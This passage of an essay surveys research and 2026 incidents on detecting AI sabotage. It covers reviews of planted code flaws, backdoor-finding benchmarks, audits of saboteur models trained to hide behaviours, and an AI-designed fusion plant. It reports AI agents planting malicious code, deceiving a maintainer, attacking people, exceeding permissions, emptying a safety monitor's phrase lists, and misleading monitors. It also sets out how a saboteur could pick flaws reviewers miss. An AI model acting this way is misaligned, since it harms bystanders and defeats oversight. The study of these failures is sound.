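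In another experiment, a critic's comments did not significantly help contractors tell working code from failing code. The researchers had ChatGPT attempt difficult programming problems many times, until they had one working and one failing solution to each. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect the comments didn't help because the model that wrote the code had many attempts at each problem, while the critic had only one attempt at finding the bug. A saboteur who writes a hundred versions of a flaw and submits the best-hidden one would have a similar advantage over a reviewer who looks once.

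The study used only short code and did not cover programs with several files or bugs spread over many lines, although Åkesson's fake-warhead program shows how well a flaw can be hidden between files. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), adds that if a task is complex enough, even an expert with a model's help may be unable to judge the answer.

### Searching compiled programs for backdoors

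Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, tested whether more recent AI models can find backdoors in programs without seeing the source code. For their benchmark, BinaryAudit, they added backdoors to real network software, such as web servers. They gave the models only the compiled programs, which consist of processor instructions and have lost most of the names and structure that help a reader.

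The models could use Ghidra and Radare2, two free tools that turn such instructions back into something like source code. In most tasks, a model had to say whether the program contained a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function containing it, so correctly guessing that there was a backdoor was not enough.

One of the backdoors made the web server lighttpd run any command that an attacker put in a particular line of a web request. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found it within five minutes. The model first searched the program's text for suspicious words and found nothing. It then listed the outside functions that each part of the program used, and saw that one part could run system commands. It traced this to a function for checking a "debug header", reconstructed the code, and confirmed that the server used it.

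The best model in the original results, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 49% of the time. One of its failures involved seven lines that the researchers had added to dnsmasq, a program that gives devices their network addresses. If a device sent a message with a certain made-up option, these lines made dnsmasq run the contents of the message as a command. Opus 4.6 found the right function and recognized that it ran a command. But dnsmasq has legitimate reasons to run scripts, and the model treated this as one of them without checking where the command came from. Merlin had also noticed something odd in the nuclear plans and accepted an innocent explanation, but the CIA had given it to him.

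When a program had no backdoor, the models still reported one, or some other problem that wasn't real, 28% of the time. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrongly reported that one server would run whatever an attacker typed into a setting for how long to store data. The program reads that setting as a number and never runs it.

The current results on Quesma's benchmark page, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, cover 26 models and 33 tasks. The best detection rate is still 49%, now reached by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 17% false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% with no false alarms at its highest effort setting, but only 9% at its standard setting. A single detection rate for AI is therefore not very informative unless the reader also knows how long the model was allowed to work.

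The 0% is encouraging, but it comes from fewer than 33 clean programs. Even with 30, a model that wrongly flags 5% of clean programs would have about a one in five chance of raising no false alarms ($0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$). The difference between 0% and 17% would matter a great deal in practice, because most programs contain no backdoor. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical malware detector should wrongly flag fewer than one clean program in 100,000.

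It is hard to say whether these scores are too low or too high as a guide to reviewing AI-written designs. Someone who commissions a program from an AI will usually have the source code, which is much easier to read. But Grabowski and colleagues made no great effort to hide the backdoors, and say that a skilled person could find them fairly easily. They also left out programs written in Go because the free tools couldn't handle them. Newer models may well score higher, though some of that improvement could come from having seen the tasks in training, since they are public.

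### Comparing each version with the last

Reviewers can do much better when they have an earlier version of the code that they trust. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, a tool that uses no language model. Lily relies on fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. For each input, it records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm only if the new version responds to an input with an unusual combination of requests and the old version does not.

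In 2011, for example, somebody added a backdoor to vsFTPd, a file-transfer server, that gave full control of the machine to anyone who typed the username ":)". That username made the server open a new connection and start a command line, which an ordinary login attempt shouldn't do. If the fuzzer happens to try it, the behaviour stands out because the previous version doesn't do the same.

Kokkonis and colleagues gave Lily ten minutes for each test. It detected an average of 90% of backdoors in 13 malicious changes to programs and raised false alarms on 0.2% of 432 harmless ones. It did worse on new releases, which bundle many changes, detecting 83% of backdoors and wrongly flagging 4.3% of sound releases. It narrowed its reports to fewer than a dozen lines, even when a release had changed millions.

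These rates are far better than those in BinaryAudit, but Lily had an easier task because it could compare the source code with an earlier version. It would miss any backdoor already in the earlier version, so it offers little help with a program that an AI wrote from scratch. It also looks for a particular kind of payload, so it would probably miss the flaw in the boiler program from the beginning. When the counter overflows and the valve stays shut, that program makes the same requests as on any day with normal pressure. Ten minutes of fuzzing might also never simulate the 45 days.

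### Reviewers tuned to stay quiet

OpenAI now uses a successor to CriticGPT on its own code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, by OpenAI's Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), reports that the tool reviews every change the company's engineers propose, along with more than 100,000 a day from outside users. The reviewer can read the whole project and run the code. In tests with GPT-5, this access let it catch more serious problems and raise fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

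The researchers deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because they expected engineers to ignore a noisy tool. They want it to make a comment only when the expected benefit is positive:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Here $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the cost that a correct comment avoids, $C_{\text{check}}$ is the cost of checking the comment, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the harm done by a wrong one. Suppose that the reviewer has a suspicion with a 10% chance of being right. If the bug would cost two hours, checking takes 15 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10, the value in minutes is

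$$0.1 \times 120 - 15 - 0.9 \times 10 = -12,$$

and the reviewer should keep quiet. If the bug could cost 100 hours, the same suspicion is worth $+576$ minutes. A tool tuned for everyday bugs will therefore suppress many suspicions that somebody worried about sabotage would want to see. Users can change this, since the reviewer accepts instructions that range from reporting only the most critical problems to reporting everything it finds. A company that relies on such a tool against planted flaws should at least check which setting it uses.

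### Whether a reviewer shares the author's blind spots

The most convenient reviewer for AI-written code is often the model that wrote it, or a closely related one. Models trained on the same data may overlook the same mistakes. As with the pairs of Hack-a-Vote auditors, an additional review helps only if it catches something the first one missed.

Repeating a review helps when the misses are random. A critic that misses a given bug in one review out of three would miss it three times in a row only about 4% of the time, if the reviews are independent. Repetition doesn't help with a blind spot, which is a flaw that the model misses every time.

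At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer found a larger share of known bugs in human-written code than in code the model had written. Its performance on AI-written code also fell faster when it had less time to think. Its comments on changes written entirely by the model led to a correction 46% of the time, compared with 53% for changes written by people.

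Shared blind spots are only one possible explanation for this pattern. Bugs in AI-written code may simply be harder for any reviewer to find. People may also be less willing to correct code they didn't write, which would lower the 46% even if the comments were just as good. The researchers consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code so far, but concede that they have no clean way to measure the problem.

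The test of known bugs also can't count the bugs that fall in a blind spot shared by earlier and later models. Its list came from comments that an earlier AI reviewer had made and the code's authors had confirmed, so it leaves out any bug that reviewer missed. The test can still show that a model misses some of the bugs a related model found.

There is also evidence that a closely related model can be a useful reviewer. CriticGPT and ChatGPT both started from the same version of GPT-4. In one experiment, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a person had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person checked the answer, and in 24% of those cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critic's help, second raters marked down only 6% of the supposedly flawless answers to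 a similar degree. CriticGPT evidently found errors that ChatGPT had made and a person had missed. The planted bugs in the same study provide no evidence about shared blind spots, however, because people wrote them.

Researchers could measure blind spots properly by having models from two families each write flawed code and then review both sets. A reviewer that missed more of its own family's flaws than the other reviewer did might just be weaker overall. But if each reviewer did worse than the other on its own family's code, a difference in skill could not explain both results.

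Using the same model family to write and review code would be riskier still if the flaws were deliberate. A model inserting a hidden flaw can review its own drafts and keep the one in which it finds nothing, much as OpenAI's contractors tried their bugs on a critic first. A closely related reviewer is then likely to overlook the flaw too. A reviewer from another company would make this harder, although two models trained on much of the same public code may still miss some of the same flaws.

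## Testing AI models themselves for sabotage

If reviewers can't find a flaw that an AI may have hidden in a design, they can also examine the AI. Investigators have far more power over a model than over a human engineer. They can run thousands of copies, put each in a different invented situation, go back to any point in a conversation and change a single sentence, and sometimes inspect the calculations inside the model. But an auditor who correctly concludes that a model is a saboteur still doesn't know what is wrong with a pump it has already designed, although the company that ordered the pump can now get a design from somebody else.

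### How a model audit works

Auditors may only be able to chat with a model. They can then write the user's messages and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. They can also write the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue, or give it an unfinished text to see how it continues when it isn't responding as the assistant. Auditors who have the model's files can use interpretability tools, which try to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts people recognise.

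Testers can't hold thousands of conversations with a model themselves, so they often use a second AI model as an auditing agent. The agent invents scenarios, plays the user, simulates the computer system, and scores how the model under test behaves.

Researchers test how well audits work by running seeded-flaw experiments on models instead of designs. They train a model to have a bad aim or habit and ask auditors who don't know the answer to find it. Auditors can succeed by telling sabotaging models from sound ones, which resembles suspecting a design, or by identifying the hidden behaviour, which is closer to locating a flaw. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a blind test of this kind in 2025 on a model with a hidden objective. Other researchers at the company have since reused the format.

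An audit has to predict what a model will do when it gets the chance, which is harder than measuring what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, observed three Claude models as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. In November 2025, it described such tests as "still nascent".

### Three saboteurs among five models

Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, produce training data, monitor other AI agents and assess new models. A model that sabotaged this work could make the next model less safe. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's usual pre-release audit would catch such a model.

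They began with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal code. To produce training examples, they instructed it to sabotage the company's work and let it plan in a private scratchpad. They then removed the instruction and the scratchpad and trained the model on the remaining answers, so that it learned to sabotage without being told to. For tasks unrelated to Anthropic, they trained on ordinary helpful answers, so that the resulting models would mostly behave normally for everyone else.

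The researchers trained three models to commit sabotage. They trained two on examples written under instructions to insert flaws that neither a user nor a monitor would notice. One of those two was also trained on fictional documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it break safety rules. The third was trained on examples written under instructions to do as much damage as possible. Some of the examples meant to be subtle still contained blatant sabotage, so all three models sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. For comparison, the researchers included two benign models, the original model and a copy of it trained on documents about how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

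In one test, an engineer asked a saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The monitor searched other models' output for phrases that suggest deception or resistance to shutdown. The saboteur replaced the lists of phrases with empty lists and reported that it had fixed the problem. This would have stopped the crashes, but only because the monitor had no phrases left to search for. A developer who checks only whether code runs, as most did in the poisoned-assistant study, would probably have accepted the repair.

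Anthropic's auditing agent, Petri, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, with the same settings as in a real audit. Samuel Bowman, who does this job in the company's real audits, then had two hours to label each of the five models as a saboteur or benign without knowing which was which. He got all five right. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Coin tosses would get all five right one time in 32, but luck is even less likely here because Bowman found several examples of blatant sabotage by every saboteur.

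Used on its own, Petri identified only the saboteur trained to do maximum damage. Its overall reports missed the other two, whose average scores looked much like those of the benign models. Petri had correctly flagged the sabotage in almost all of the individual transcripts, but the evidence got lost when it combined them. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 transcripts show clear sabotage and score 10 out of 10, while the others average 3. The overall average is then 3.07, too small a rise to stand out.

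Bowman had two hours for 2,100 transcripts, so he couldn't read everything either. He read a selection of those with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour, which was enough to expose the two saboteurs that Petri's reports had missed. An automated auditor might have done nearly as well if it had listed its ten worst transcripts instead of only summarising and averaging.

The benign models also raised some suspicion. In one transcript, the model that the researchers had started from gave a clearly false report when it was supposed to be monitoring another AI. Bowman found no other clear sabotage by that model, but he would have investigated it further in a real audit. He accused neither benign model, but two models are far too few to establish a false-alarm rate. An auditor who wrongly accused 30% of benign models would still clear both about half the time ($0.7^2 = 0.49$).

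Both benign models behaved worse in general than the Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic released. According to Treutlein and colleagues, Petri would have caught all three saboteurs on its own if they had been compared with the released model. So the score of one in three partly reflects a difficult comparison. But a company auditing a new model may face the same difficulty, because it doesn't yet know how much odd behaviour is normal for that model.

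### Why an overt saboteur is easier to catch

Treutlein and colleagues call their saboteurs overt because they had not trained the models to hide from auditors. The models sometimes wrote down their aim. In one scenario, an employee pressed a saboteur to release another AI model without permission. The saboteur rightly refused, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would have found nothing wrong. But in its private reasoning, the saboteur mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that refusing might earn trust it could exploit later.

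A real saboteur might not leave such notes. The researchers suspect that some confessions came from their training method, which used examples written by a model explicitly told to commit sabotage. The audit probably didn't depend on these confessions, since Bowman also found that every saboteur had taken harmful actions.

A model that made only the kinds of errors honest models make would be much harder to catch. When the researchers asked an AI grader to look for subtle flaws that could indicate sabotage, it also reported some in the benign models' work. To catch such a model, auditors may have to compare error rates instead of looking for one incriminating transcript. Suppose an honest model makes a serious error in 5% of tasks and a saboteur in 7%. Auditors would need roughly 2,200 tasks from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and someone would have to find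 the errors in all of them. They would also need a model they know to be honest and equally capable, which is another form of trusted reference.

A model could also behave well whenever it noticed signs of a test and sabotage work only in real use. An audit could then run for weeks without triggering the sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues did not train any of their saboteurs to do this. Their models even sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

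### Models that don't confess

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied models that conceal a behaviour. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, and trained four models to have each one. All 56 models started from Llama 3.3 70B, which is freely available.

The four versions differed in how the researchers had taught the behaviour and how they had taught the model to hide it. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents. Before being trained to hide it, the models taught with conversations admitted the behaviour about 9% of the time when asked, and those taught with documents about 51%. The stronger of the two methods for teaching concealment reduced these figures to about 1% and 2%.

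An auditing agent then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model and write its system prompt, and it kept a log of its observations. At the end it listed up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model decided whether any of them was correct. The researchers tried 13 sets of tools and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set, for a total of 896 investigations per set.

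With chat alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. It readily found behaviours that appear in almost every conversation, such as flattery, but often missed those that depend on context because it never saw them happen. The two best sets of tools raised the success rate to just over 50%. Both used a helper model to try many prompts on the target and give the agent all the answers.

One target praised everything that Anthropic's researchers showed it but treated everyone else normally. To see the praise, an auditor would have to think of posing as an Anthropic researcher. With one of the two best tools, the agent instead had the target write messages that a user might send. The target had learned from conversations with Anthropic staff, so some of its messages began by saying the user worked there. When the agent sent these messages back, the target responded with praise. The agent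 had then found both the trigger and its effect, which is what Thomas and Francillon require for a backdoor.

Interpretability tools helped less on average but made a large difference in a few cases. For one group of models, chat alone never exposed their opposition to AI regulation, but a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words raised the success rate to 88%.

Sheshadri and colleagues checked what each tool could reveal by itself, and found that the agent often missed the right answer even when a tool gave it good evidence. Sometimes the agent used a productive tool only five to ten times and went back to chatting. It also followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and took it for something incidental. Claude Opus 4.6 had made a similar mistake in BinaryAudit, where it found the backdoor's code and explained it away. A company that buys an auditing tool should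 therefore test it with the person or agent who will use it.

The 37% and 50% scores are less impressive given that the agent could make up to nine wrong guesses without penalty. If it had known the list of 14 behaviours, it could have named ten at random and succeeded 71% of the time without examining the model. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate. Most of the behaviours concern what a model says in conversation, so the scores are only a rough guide to how well an agent could find a model that plants flaws in designs.

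### Malicious code that nobody asked for

Treutlein's saboteur models behaved as they had been trained to. In July 2026, however, AI agents tried to get malicious code into real software although nobody had trained or told them to.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The agents had to obtain protected data from a simulated company network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that developers use to block hacking. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

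In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and tried to deceive the maintainer into approving it. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent kept trying for 34 hours, and the project had no connection to AISI or the exercise. A bystander who read the change warned publicly that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

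AISI found no evidence of harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. The maintainer's refusal shows that reviewers can catch such an attempt without being warned that an AI is targeting them, but one case can't establish how often they would. AISI said it was rechecking its earlier tests for similar unnoticed behaviour.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures are not a fair comparison of the models. Most of the actions were part of one agent's campaign, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and used things that an earlier agent had left online.

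In another incident, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, during one of the company's own tests, and nobody stopped it. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic reported that 15 real systems installed the package.

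AI agents can also pressure maintainers to accept code that isn't malicious. Anthropic (2026) recounts that a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library, rejected a change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

On 28 September 2026, AISI published the results of a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI tested the model before its public release, with the cyber classifiers off, in a simulation that put no real project at risk. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, although nobody had asked for one. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they use. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

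Astra often asked for permission first. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

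The reviewer in the simulation, unlike the real maintainer, approved the malicious code, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. The 29.2% figure therefore depends partly on how careful that reviewer was, as well as on what Astra was willing and able to do. AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

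OpenAI concluded from its own tests that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one OpenAI simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, while Sol received 73. One of Astra's flags was for changing a script to get around a safeguard.

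Both results can be correct. AISI drew on earlier incidents to build its test and, as Punto Informatico reports, gave Astra a summary of failed attempts at the task at the start. The 29.2% figure therefore applies to a situation that was already likely to go wrong. OpenAI's figure comes to about one serious flag in 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a company that gave Astra 1,000 such tasks a day could expect a serious flag every day or two.

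### Over-eager pursuit of a task or a hidden aim

These models may not intend to sabotage anything. According to AISI, the agent in the July incident was trying to finish the exercise, kept looking for another way in, and attacked the project because it wrongly concluded that this would help. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Less dramatic rule-breaking is also common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests, and that Sol did so in 12.6% of them.

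Anthropic investigated the PyPI incident and three others in which its models had broken into real systems. It found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task, but it did find recklessness and what it called biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Mythos 5, for example, kept describing the internet as a simulation despite strong evidence that it was real.

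Later experiments make it harder to excuse the behaviour as a misunderstanding. On 23 October, AISI published a study in which it restarted Mythos 5 partway through the July exercise with edited information. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express) reports that telling the model its target was a real person with no link to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out. Anthropic published its own replay of the incident the same day. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports attack rates of 83% for Mythos 5 and between 0% and 13% for three other models.

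I still think over-eagerness is the better explanation. A model that cares too little about harm will attack a bystander when that seems useful for its task, and we don't need to assume any further aim to explain what has been published so far. But the replays started partway through a hacking exercise, so we can't infer much from them about what Mythos 5 would do in ordinary work.

The maintainer had to deal with the same malicious code whatever the reason for it. An over-eager model could also plant a flaw in a design. Suppose a company asks a model for a bracket that weighs less than 200 grams and passes a strength test, but no bracket can do both. The model might alter the test file so that a weak bracket passes, and describe the change as a correction. That is a planted flaw because the model disguised a defect on purpose, even though it did so only to get the bracket approved.

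The reason matters more for prevention. A company can make an over-eager model less likely to fake success by checking that the task is possible and by letting the model report failure without penalty. Neither measure would do much to stop a model that deliberately designed the bracket to break.

An over-eager model's reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. When Anthropic ran one of its automated monitors on the PyPI incident, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. For Treutlein's saboteurs, by contrast, the private reasoning contained some of the most incriminating evidence. An auditor could judge the actions first and read the model's explanation afterwards.

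### What developers conclude about the risk

Developers publish assessments of how likely their models are to cause serious harm through sabotage or other misaligned behaviour, and these rely heavily on audits. Treutlein and colleagues mention that Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* cited pre-release audits as evidence that Anthropic's models at the time were unlikely to sabotage the company.

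The record of Mythos 5 is a reason to treat that evidence with caution. In tests before its release in June 2026, Anthropic rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that the models could solve only by breaking the rules. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. The company acknowledged that its audits had not detected misalignment this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

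Of two newer models, Claude Opus 5 did something severely harmful in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. These rates probably exaggerate the danger in ordinary use, because the auditing agent was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the runs with severe harm, the models also always correctly described at least part of the situation as fake.

Time can also limit testing. Before giving its staff wider access to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to look for misalignment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, while the company was monitoring the model's use. Three days after publishing its April assessment of that model, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic added a correction making clear that it had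 tried to defeat only one key component of its monitoring system.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. A customer can't infer from this rating that a particular design contains no planted flaw, because the rating covers only catastrophes and a model could spoil many ordinary products without causing one.

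OpenAI has also become more cautious. On 9 September it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Its tests also indicated that Astra could evade monitors that read its reasoning, although most of this evidence came from cases in which OpenAI had told it to try. The company later postponed the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and Punto Informatico links that decision to the same kind of unauthorised behaviour. Because audits can miss problems, researchers in AI control also design restrictions and monitoring meant to limit the harm a misaligned model could do.

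These assessments can go out of date within months. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had again switched off the safeguards and told the models to attack, so the test measured their ability rather than their inclination. But a more capable model can probably also hide a flaw better, and a reassuring audit of GPT-6 Astra would be weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra.

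## Reviewing a power plant designed by a possibly misaligned AI

Suppose an energy company asks an AI to design a fusion power plant. The AI delivers thousands of drawings and calculations, and one calculation overstates a part's safety margin. It gives the part's capacity as three times its normal load, but the true figure is 1.2 times. The plant would run normally until an unusually heavy load broke the part. Auditing the AI wouldn't reveal which calculation is wrong, so somebody has to review the design.

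### Three illustrative calculations

The recorded reviews of planted flaws involved software, chips and one set of weapon plans, so nobody knows how often reviewers would catch such a flaw in the design of a fusion plant. The calculations below use assumed detection rates and are only illustrations.

Start with a detection rate of 25%, as in Operation Merlin, and assume that reviewers find each flaw independently. If the AI has planted ten flaws, the chance of finding at least one is

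$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 94\%,$$

but the chance of finding all ten is $0.25^{10}$, or about one in a million. If the AI has planted only one flaw, the reviewers find it one time in four.

How many flaws a sabotaging AI should insert depends on what the company does when it finds one. If the company repairs the flaw and builds the plant anyway, the AI should insert several, since three flaws give it a 98% chance that at least one survives. If the company rejects the whole design over any flaw, the AI does best with a single flaw, which escapes 75% of the time, while three would all escape only 42% of the time. Rejecting flawed designs therefore lowers the AI's chances even if the reviewers get no better. But large designs also contain accidental flaws, so a company that followed this rule strictly might never build anything.

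Suppose five reviewers each find a given flaw half the time. If they are independent, at least one of them finds it $1 - 0.5^5 \approx 97\%$ of the time. If they all have the same blind spots, that falls to 50%, the same as for a single reviewer.

Real reviewers probably fall in between. For example, all five might overlook the same 20% of flaws and each find 62.5% of the rest independently. Each reviewer would still find half of all flaws, but together they would find

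$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.375^5) \approx 79\%.$$

Hiring more reviewers of the same kind could never raise this above 80%.

In this example, the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0.25, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that both reviewers always miss the same flaws. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a similar figure for AI judges, which are language models that choose the better of two answers. They made ten judges from five models by giving each model two styles of instruction. The average correlation between the judges' errors, $\bar{\rho}$, was 0.21. They then estimated how many independent judges would provide as much evidence as these $n = 10$:

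$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}} \approx 3.5.$$

They caution that this number doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. Choosing between two answers is also very different from checking an engineering design, so the correlation there could be higher or lower.

The last calculation concerns what the company should believe after a review. Suppose 1% of designs are sabotaged, and reviewers flag 90% of the sabotaged designs and 10% of the sound ones. For 10,000 designs, the results would be:

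| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged | 90 | 10 |
| Sound | 990 | 8,910 |

Of the 8,920 designs that the review clears, 10 (about 0.1%) are sabotaged, so a cleared design is about nine times less likely to be sabotaged than an unreviewed one. But of the 1,080 designs that it flags, only 90 (about 8%) are sabotaged, so 11 of every 12 flagged designs are sound.

If the reviewers flagged only 25% of the sabotaged designs, a cleared design would still have about a 0.8% chance of being sabotaged, only slightly lower than the 1% before the review. The 1% is the hardest number to justify. A misaligned model might sabotage every design it produces, in which case the 1% is the company's estimate of the probability that the model is a saboteur. If the company builds 50 plants from one cleared design, any flaw the reviewers missed will be in all of them.

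### Why an AI's design may be harder to review

Many of the reviewers in the recorded cases could compare the work with a sound reference. Hack-a-Vote's auditors remembered the original program, and the chip inspectors had the layout. Nobody has operated a commercial fusion power plant, so the company can't get drawings of a working one for comparison.

The physics would also be unfamiliar. An experienced bridge engineer can often see that a beam is too thin because she has seen hundreds of beams. Few people have comparable experience with a part that sits close to a fusion reaction for years, and there may be no data to check how it ages. Wheeler concluded from the underhanded-cryptography contest that specialised fields need specialist reviewers. A fusion company would need them in several fields. If only one person can judge a particular calculation, nobody else at the company can catch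 an error that person misses.

The length of the design also makes it hard to review. If it fills 100,000 pages and a careful reviewer reads ten pages an hour, one reading takes 10,000 hours. Twenty reviewers working full-time could finish in about three months, but each would have seen only 5% of the design. The overstated margin might depend on a load in one reviewer's share and a temperature in another's. The AI could also produce a revised design much faster than the reviewers could read it.

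Finally, the AI may have learned how reviewers work from the published contest entries, the judges' comments and the manuals of the tools that reviewers use. In the example with shared blind spots, the five reviewers find 79% of flaws on average. An AI that knew which 20% they all overlook would plant one of those, and the detection rate would be zero. Wheeler's advice to keep some checks private would partly help, but the company would have to keep those checks from the AI in all other work too, including when asking it to help write test plans.

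### What reviewers can demand of an AI

The company can also do things with an AI that it could not do with a human engineer, such as have fifty fresh copies of the model design the same part without seeing each other's work. If 49 of them calculate a margin of about 1.2 and one calculates 3, the reviewers know to examine the discrepancy. But copies of the same model may well choose the same trick without communicating, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the part is sound.

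Asking for more designs also gives reviewers more chances to catch the AI. If each of ten designs contains one planted flaw and reviewers have a 25% chance of finding each flaw, they will find at least one 94% of the time. A human saboteur could avoid this risk by refusing the request or resigning.

The reviewers can make the AI justify every part, with a calculation and a source for each number, and reject any part that lacks them. This would be tedious for a person but takes an AI little effort. The justifications could also be false, so the reviewers should rely only on what they can check for themselves, as Yee and Wagner's reviewers did. They can also ask the AI what might go wrong with the plant, but the answer will help little if they can't judge it.

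Finding one deliberate flaw is also a reason to distrust all of the AI's work, because every copy of the model comes from the same training, whereas an engineer who sabotages a drawing may have honest colleagues. But it is difficult to recognise that a flaw is deliberate. The CIA's evaluation team fixed several planted flaws without suspecting anything, and an overstated margin can easily pass for a mistake. The company could avoid having to judge intent by deciding in advance how many serious errors it will accept, whatever the explanation.

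The human detection rates are therefore probably higher than reviewers would achieve if they only read what the AI has written. They may be lower than a company would achieve by using all of these powers, but no recorded case has tested that.

### Simpler designs

Yee kept his voting program short so that people could check it. A company could similarly make a plant's design easier to check by telling the AI to use standard parts and established formulas wherever possible. Much of a fusion plant, such as the steam turbines and cooling pumps, could be ordinary equipment that engineers already understand, and reviewers would have trusted references to compare it with.

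A rule from programming could help with the rest. MISRA C, a set of guidelines for writing critical software in C, restricts many risky constructions but allows exceptions. According to a paper that Wheeler quotes, a programmer may use such a construction only if it is necessary and safe, and if a colleague can "easily and quickly be convinced" of both. Applied to the plant, the rule would require the AI to convince reviewers that any unusual part is necessary and safe. If they couldn't follow its reasons, they would reject the part without having to prove that anything was wrong with it.

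The rule works only if the company can do without the designs it refuses. If nobody knows how to build a working fusion plant from familiar parts, the AI's design will be valuable because of its unusual parts. Simplicity also protects less against an overstated safety margin than against an elaborate trick, because even the simplest drawing can contain a wrong number. But a simple design does give reviewers fewer numbers to check.

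### Independent recalculation

Engineers can check a number in the design by recalculating it with their own software and measurements. If the AI copied a part's strength incorrectly or made an arithmetic error, the two results will differ. The engineers don't have to understand how the AI hid the flaw, or even suspect that there is one.

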